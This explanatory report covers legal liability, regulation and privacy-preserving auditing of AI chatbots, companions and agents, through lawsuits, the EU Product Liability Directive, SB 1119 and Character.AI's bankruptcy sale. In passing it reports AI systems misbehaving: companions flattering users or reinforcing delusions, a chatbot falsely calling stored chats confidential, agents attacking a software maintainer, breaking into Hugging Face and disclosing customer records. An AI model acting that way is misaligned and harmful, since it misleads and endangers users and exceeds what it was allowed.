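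The chat records are central to the case. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. The parents also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If this is accurate, the classifier worked and the failure was in the response to its flags, as it was when OpenAI's staff let a cybersecurity test continue after an alert. The flags would also help show that the company could have foreseen the danger.

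Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death. According to *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the company said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had risk factors before he began using it. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's account.

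The defense can cite the more than 100 crisis referrals in the transcripts as evidence that the safeguard ran, while the plaintiffs can cite them as evidence that it kept running without changing what happened. The misuse argument looks weaker, because a company that trains its model to respond to suicidal users expects to have some. Section 230 also seems a poor fit, since ChatGPT writes its own replies.

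No court has resolved these arguments. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the case with 11 others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The judge paused all 12 cases until one judge could be assigned to handle them together. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December, more than 15 months after the Raines sued, families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

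### Lawsuits as audits after the fact

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, can work like an audit. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects claimants to seek OpenAI's safety evaluations, internal messages and records of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures). The claimants' lawyers told the court to expect terabytes of data.

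Discovery can go further than most audits that companies allow. METR could study only questions it had agreed on with OpenAI, and an auditor under SB 1119 is entitled only to necessary documents. In discovery, a claimant's lawyers can question an executive under oath about why the company rejected a warning.

Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations overrode its safety team, which had recommended referring the attacker's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Internal messages and sworn testimony might show who is right, but testing ChatGPT could not.

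This kind of audit starts only after someone has come to harm, and it covers only what is relevant to the claims. Procedure can delay it further, as when the February order barred the claimants from filing discovery motions during the pause. Companies can also ask a judge to keep evidence secret. Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character Technologies called them trade secrets.

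A settlement usually ends discovery, and other users may never learn what the lawyers found. State attorneys general could prevent some of this in their own cases by requiring providers to publish safety records as a condition of settling.

### Who answers for an agent

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

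Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

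Moffatt's case was easy because he had a screenshot, a clear loss and a direct relationship with the airline. If an AI agent had sold him the discounted ticket, Air Canada might have argued that the agent exceeded its authority. Courts usually reject that argument when the customer had no way to know the limits of that authority.

The 2026 appeals court ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated an agent's access as that of the shopper who used it. Both decisions tied the system's conduct to the party using it, the airline in one case and the shopper in the other, so they are consistent on this point even though they look contradictory. Neither settles who pays when an agent does something nobody asked it to do, like the attack on the matplotlib maintainer. Such a case could involve the user, the operator and the model provider.

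| Party | Reason to hold it responsible | Its likely defence | Record that could settle the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gave the instruction or approved the act | The agent went beyond the request | The instruction and what the approval screen showed |
| Operator | Chose the agent's prompt, tools and permissions | The model ignored a clear rule | The settings in force at the time |
| Model provider | Trained the model and knew its weaknesses | The operator removed a safeguard or ignored a warning | The model version, test results and warnings to customers |

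A software supplier can sometimes be sued even when another company uses the software. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that employers had delegated screening decisions to the company.

Companies can also use contracts to decide in advance who pays. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. Such a contract is unlikely to bind outsiders, who never agreed to it. But customers may be least able to prevent the losses, since they can't inspect the model or change how the bank tests it.

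### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make some of these claims easier, but only for products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a new model turns an existing app into a new product.

The Directive defines software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces a recital under which cloud software is a product but information is not. European courts may therefore have to distinguish, much as Conway did, between a faulty app and the content it displays.

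A company that sells an agent or companion under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company supplies the model. The model provider can be liable too, if its model made the product defective. When both are liable, the injured person can generally claim the full amount from either company, and neither can use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person. This would help the family of a teenager harmed by a companion app whose small developer can't pay, because the family could claim from the model provider instead.

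But the Directive covers only some kinds of damage. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, so someone could claim for diagnosed depression but not for ordinary loneliness. It also covers property damage, unless the owner uses the property only for work. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, she can claim for the lost data, but if it sends her savings to a fraudster, she would need to rely on other law. The customers whose records the office agent disclosed would need data protection law, because the Directive covers destroyed or corrupted data but not leaked data.

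For a claimant who does have a qualifying injury, the rules on evidence work as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as screenshots of a harmful conversation.
2. At her request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
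4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
5. If the case is still too difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court can presume a defect, causation or both. She must first show that what the court would presume is likely.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

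Chambers describes the presumption in step 3 as a powerful incentive for manufacturers to cooperate. It is a weaker incentive to keep records, because a company has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and one that routinely deletes its logs may have nothing to withhold. But that company would struggle to rebut a presumption under step 5. If the parents have screenshots of one terrible reply, an operator with full logs could show which model wrote it and what the crisis protocol did next, while an operator without logs could only deny that the product was faulty.

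Companies may need these records for years. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and normally must sue within ten years of the product reaching the market. A company that keeps records only for the AI Act's six-month minimum may therefore lack the evidence it needs to defend itself.

Published outside tests can also help claimants. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. That defence is hard to sustain once researchers have published the failure. Showing that the defect arose after release is also no defence if it came from a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update.

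A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue AI companies for negligence, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with agents, some of which happened during testing, before commercial release. In October, lawmakers were divided over whether to revive the rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap for losses like Hugging Face's, because it compensates only natural persons and most of the agents that broke in were copies of an unreleased model.

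### What regulators have done

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companions for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. It used its Section 6(b) power, which lets it demand information for a study without alleging that anyone broke the law. Such studies can expose internal practices at several companies at once, but they are slow. The FTC's earlier study of social media companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companions would appear in mid-2029.

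In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked for independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval, and for commitments by 16 January 2026. The letter was not binding, but the attorneys general can sue companies under existing state law.

Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The complaints also cite OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

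Suing over misleading statements avoids the hardest part of cases like Garcia's, which is proving that a particular conversation caused a death. A state usually has to show instead that a claim would mislead consumers. These suits also give companies a reason to make their public claims match their internal tests. But they could also penalise openness and lead companies to publish less, so this approach works best where the law also requires disclosure.

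In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no age checks. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for processing data without a proper legal basis and for failures over transparency and children's access. It also found that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient. The order protected users more than two years before the fine, which did not by itself fix the age checks.

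Courts can also move quickly when a claimant asks for an order instead of money. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within about a week a California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). To seek such an order, someone has to know about the danger in advance, and parents may not know if their teenager uses an AI companion in private.

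### Whether liability deters

Suppose a safeguard costs an operator $4 million a year and would prevent two deaths. If every bereaved family would otherwise sue and win $10 million, the safeguard would save the operator $16 million after its cost. If only one family in ten would, the expected damages would fall to $2 million, and an operator that cared only about money would not adopt the safeguard. Families may never see the conversations, and those who do may lack the money or strength for years in court. Fines can make up part of the difference, but most of California's penalties under SB 1119, for example, start in July 2027.

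Delay weakens the incentive further, particularly for a startup that needs to grow before its money runs out. A company also can't pay more than it has, and Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A company that settles still pays, but secret terms keep competitors from knowing how much a similar design might cost them.

Lawsuits may influence companies anyway. OpenAI published its account of ChatGPT's safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and soon promised parental controls. Character.AI announced its ban on users under 18 a year after Garcia's lawsuit. But both companies also faced bad publicity, and by the time of the ban the FTC had opened an inquiry and California had passed a new law, so we can't tell from these changes how much the lawsuits contributed.

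Insurance can weaken deterrence, because a fully insured company doesn't pay for the harm it causes. Some insurers are now limiting that cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from certain policies, though AIG had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

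An insurance exclusion gives a large company more reason to prevent harm, since it will have to pay any damages itself, but if a small operator has few assets, its victims may go unpaid. Legislators could require such operators to carry insurance for serious injuries. Insurers would then have good reason to demand outside tests and proper records before offering cover, and could charge more when an operator refuses. But they would price only the harms they expect to pay for, so they would have little reason to test for the slow growth of dependence if courts rarely award damages for it.

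## The privacy cost of keeping conversations for inspection

An auditor has to read a person's conversations with a companion to find out what it did to them. Many users assume that nobody will read these conversations. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that when people asked Character.AI's chatbot whether their chats were private, it described itself as "a safe, confidential space". But the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Agents' logs can expose people too, though a refund record reveals much less than a year of personal conversations with a companion.

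### What SB 1119 makes operators keep

From July 2027, California's SB 1119 will require operators that admit children to preserve some conversations about self-harm. According to the text on GovBuddy, the duty applies once an operator has given notice under the law's rule on credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or been seriously harmed by self-harm because of the conversations. The operator must then keep any record that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in a usable, exportable form. It can't delete the child's account during that time.

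Companies must preserve these cases for three years, and child safety audits take place every two years, so an auditor should be able to see every case preserved since the last audit. But the preservation duty applies to companies of any revenue, while the audit requirement exempts most dedicated companion companies until 2032. Until then, these companies must keep some of their most sensitive conversations even though no auditor has to look at them. Prosecutors and families could still demand those conversations in a lawsuit.

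The first trigger also seems to have a gap. If an operator responds to an imminent threat by connecting the child to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent, it arguably hasn't "provided notice", so it might not have to keep the conversation unless it learns of serious harm. Legislators could close this gap by requiring an operator to keep the conversation whenever it finds such a threat, however it responds.

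Even then, the law would preserve few of the conversations that contain the worst failures. If a teenager writes that he wants to hurt himself and the character continues the role-play, the operator may never detect a threat, so it can delete the conversation as usual. The law also doesn't require the operator to keep the model version and settings with the conversation, so an auditor may be unable to replay it.

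The teenager gives up some control over what he wrote. The operator must warn him that it may notify a linked parent, but doesn't have to tell him that it is keeping the conversation. His parents can also ask for his data, within the limits of California's general privacy law. The preservation section has no exception for requests that would put the child at risk, as a father's request could if his son had told the companion that his father hits him.

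### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Courts can require a company to keep far more than a safety law does. *The New York Times* and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, but for more than four months it had to keep the deleted chats of people who had nothing to do with the case.

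That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only conversations related to the claims. Wang considered the others relevant too, partly because they could affect OpenAI's fair use defence. To protect users, she relied on the sampling, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could read the conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

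An auditor of companions also needs ordinary conversations, because she can't calculate a failure rate from the failures alone. But she would need far fewer than the 20 million OpenAI had to produce. Even looking for a failure that occurs in 1 of every 5,000 conversations would take 15,000, less than a thousandth as many.

The case also showed that a company can keep a promise to delete conversations only until a court orders otherwise. The surest protection is therefore not to store them at all, but then nobody can audit them.

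### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Stored conversations can also outlast the company that collected them. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and offered its assets for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale involving user data (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia proposed nine conditions for handling the data. The company's standard sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

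On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned auction of Character.AI users' chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the data for sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests.

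Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the only bidder disclosed at that point, had existed for one day when the company picked it to open the bidding. The company later revealed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was backing the bidder, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and business. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. User data will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters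 and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to its privacy standards. The sale still needs approval from the court, which will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

Excluding children's accounts from the sale meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, but it probably won't exclude every child. Character.AI's 2025 ban on under-18s gave any child who wanted to keep chatting a reason to register as an adult, and that child's chats could go to the buyer with the adults'. The buyer also gets the AI models, which may have learned from children's conversations. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale of data and models until it knows how the company built the models.

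The announcement doesn't explain what will happen to the excluded chats. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence for the lawsuits and investigations the company faces over harm to children. The court could instead have an independent custodian hold them under seal until those cases end.

### Age checks and anonymous use

To protect children's data or give children a safer version of its app, an operator must find out which users are children, so it has to assess the adults too. Suppose an app has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are children, and estimates age from how people use it. If its software identifies 90% of the children and mistakes 3% of the adults for children, it will flag 900,000 children and 270,000 adults. Those adults must then prove their age or accept the children's version.

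Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that age checks end anonymous use. A woman who wants to ask a chatbot about a violent partner may decide not to if she must first show her passport. Identity documents can also leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach involving a supplier may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the supplier had used to review appeals about age.

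The California Senate Judiciary Committee made its case for SB 1119 by citing studies of how addictive companion chatbots are and incidents in which users harmed or killed themselves. This evidence is a good reason to protect children, but it doesn't address the objection about adults. The law addresses part of that objection, because a phone sends the app an age bracket rather than a name or date of birth, and an operator can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's protections.

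An adult who stays anonymous under that option gets a companion that, by default, has no memory and stops after two hours a day. The operator can't change those settings until it actually knows she is an adult. On the web, where there may be no signal from a phone, age checks could be more intrusive. A separate company could do them, tell the operator only whether the user is an adult, and delete the documents, so that no single database would link a passport to a conversation.

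### Ways to inspect conversations without exposing users

Software can remove names, addresses and account numbers before an auditor reads a conversation, but the remaining details may still identify the user. In 2006, AOL published search records with numbers in place of users' names, and *New York Times* reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Users usually reveal more to a companion than to a search engine. A sixteen-year-old boy might mention that he plays the cello and lives in a town of 20,000 people. If the town has 120 boys his age and one in 30 plays the cello, only four fit that description. If he also mentions his parents' recent divorce, he may be the only one who fits.

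The software could remove those details as well, but if it also removes his age, the auditor can't tell that the companion was flirting with a child. If each conversation has a new random code, she can't see him become dependent on the companion over months, but if they all share one code, his details accumulate in one file.

Sampling reduces the number of people exposed, but it doesn't protect those whose conversations the auditor reads. It also misses rare failures. If she draws 15,000 of an app's 10 million weekly conversations, someone who has 20 conversations that week has about a 3% chance that she will read at least one. If she draws a new sample every week for a year, the chance rises to about 79%. The heaviest users, who may be the most dependent, are therefore the most likely to have their conversations read.

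A language model can read the conversations and give the auditor only summaries. Anthropic's tool Clio works roughly this way. It groups similar conversations and hides groups that come from too few users. The auditor doesn't see the exact wording, and would miss a failure that affected 12 people if each group must include at least 50. A summary may still contain a revealing detail. Someone could also learn about a person who deleted their account by comparing reports from before and after the deletion.

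The auditor also depends on the company's model to detect the harm. She could test this by having scripted harmful conversations through ordinary accounts and counting how many appear in the summaries. If she planted 100 and the system found 60, she would know that it misses many, without reading anyone's chats.

An auditor who reviews conversations on site can read the original text but can't take a copy away. This makes a leak less likely, although she may still recognise someone she knows. The limits that SB 1119 allows on her notes could make it hard for her to support her findings later or for a second expert to check them.

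Users can also donate their conversations, which is the only one of these methods that relies on their consent. Studies of donated chats miss the conversations of people who are too ashamed to share them. Donors also can't consent for the friends and relatives they write about, and mentioning a friend's illness or a sister's pregnancy could identify both the donor and the other person.

### Keeping every chat, flagged chats or statistics

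The data an operator chooses to store determines which of these methods an auditor can use later. In the earlier example of a million messages, the crisis classifier catches 450 of 500 real warning signs and wrongly flags about 10,000 other messages.

| Audit question | Every chat | Flagged chats only | Statistics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many crisis referrals did the app issue? | Yes | Only if it flags every referral | Yes, if the operator counted them |
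| What did the companion write after a flag? | Yes | Yes, if the replies are included | No |
| How many flags were false alarms? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many people in danger did the classifier miss? | Yes, by checking unflagged messages | No | No |
| Did the character become more possessive over six months? | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Did late-night use rise after an update? | Yes | No | Yes, if the operator recorded it |

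Keeping only flagged chats shrinks the archive by about 99%, though most of the remaining chats are false alarms. The archive is also a list of people the company considers vulnerable, much like the risk scores in Character.AI's sale. Keeping only statistics exposes people least, provided the groups are large enough, but auditors can then answer only questions that someone thought of in advance.

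The number of people the classifier missed is probably the most important figure for safety, but it is hard to measure. About 1 in 20,000 unflagged messages is a real warning sign, so an auditor would need to check about 60,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. The operator could store a random sample of that size for a few months, have a model read it first, and let people read only the messages it picks out. An auditor could then use this sample, along with flagged chats and statistics, to look for missed warnings without the operator keeping everything.

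To detect slow harms such as growing dependence, an auditor needs long chat histories, and it is better to get them from volunteers than from a permanent archive of everyone's chats. The operator should also encrypt whatever it keeps and leave the key with an outside custodian. A court could still order the custodian to decrypt a file, but someone who bought the data in a bankruptcy couldn't read the conversations.
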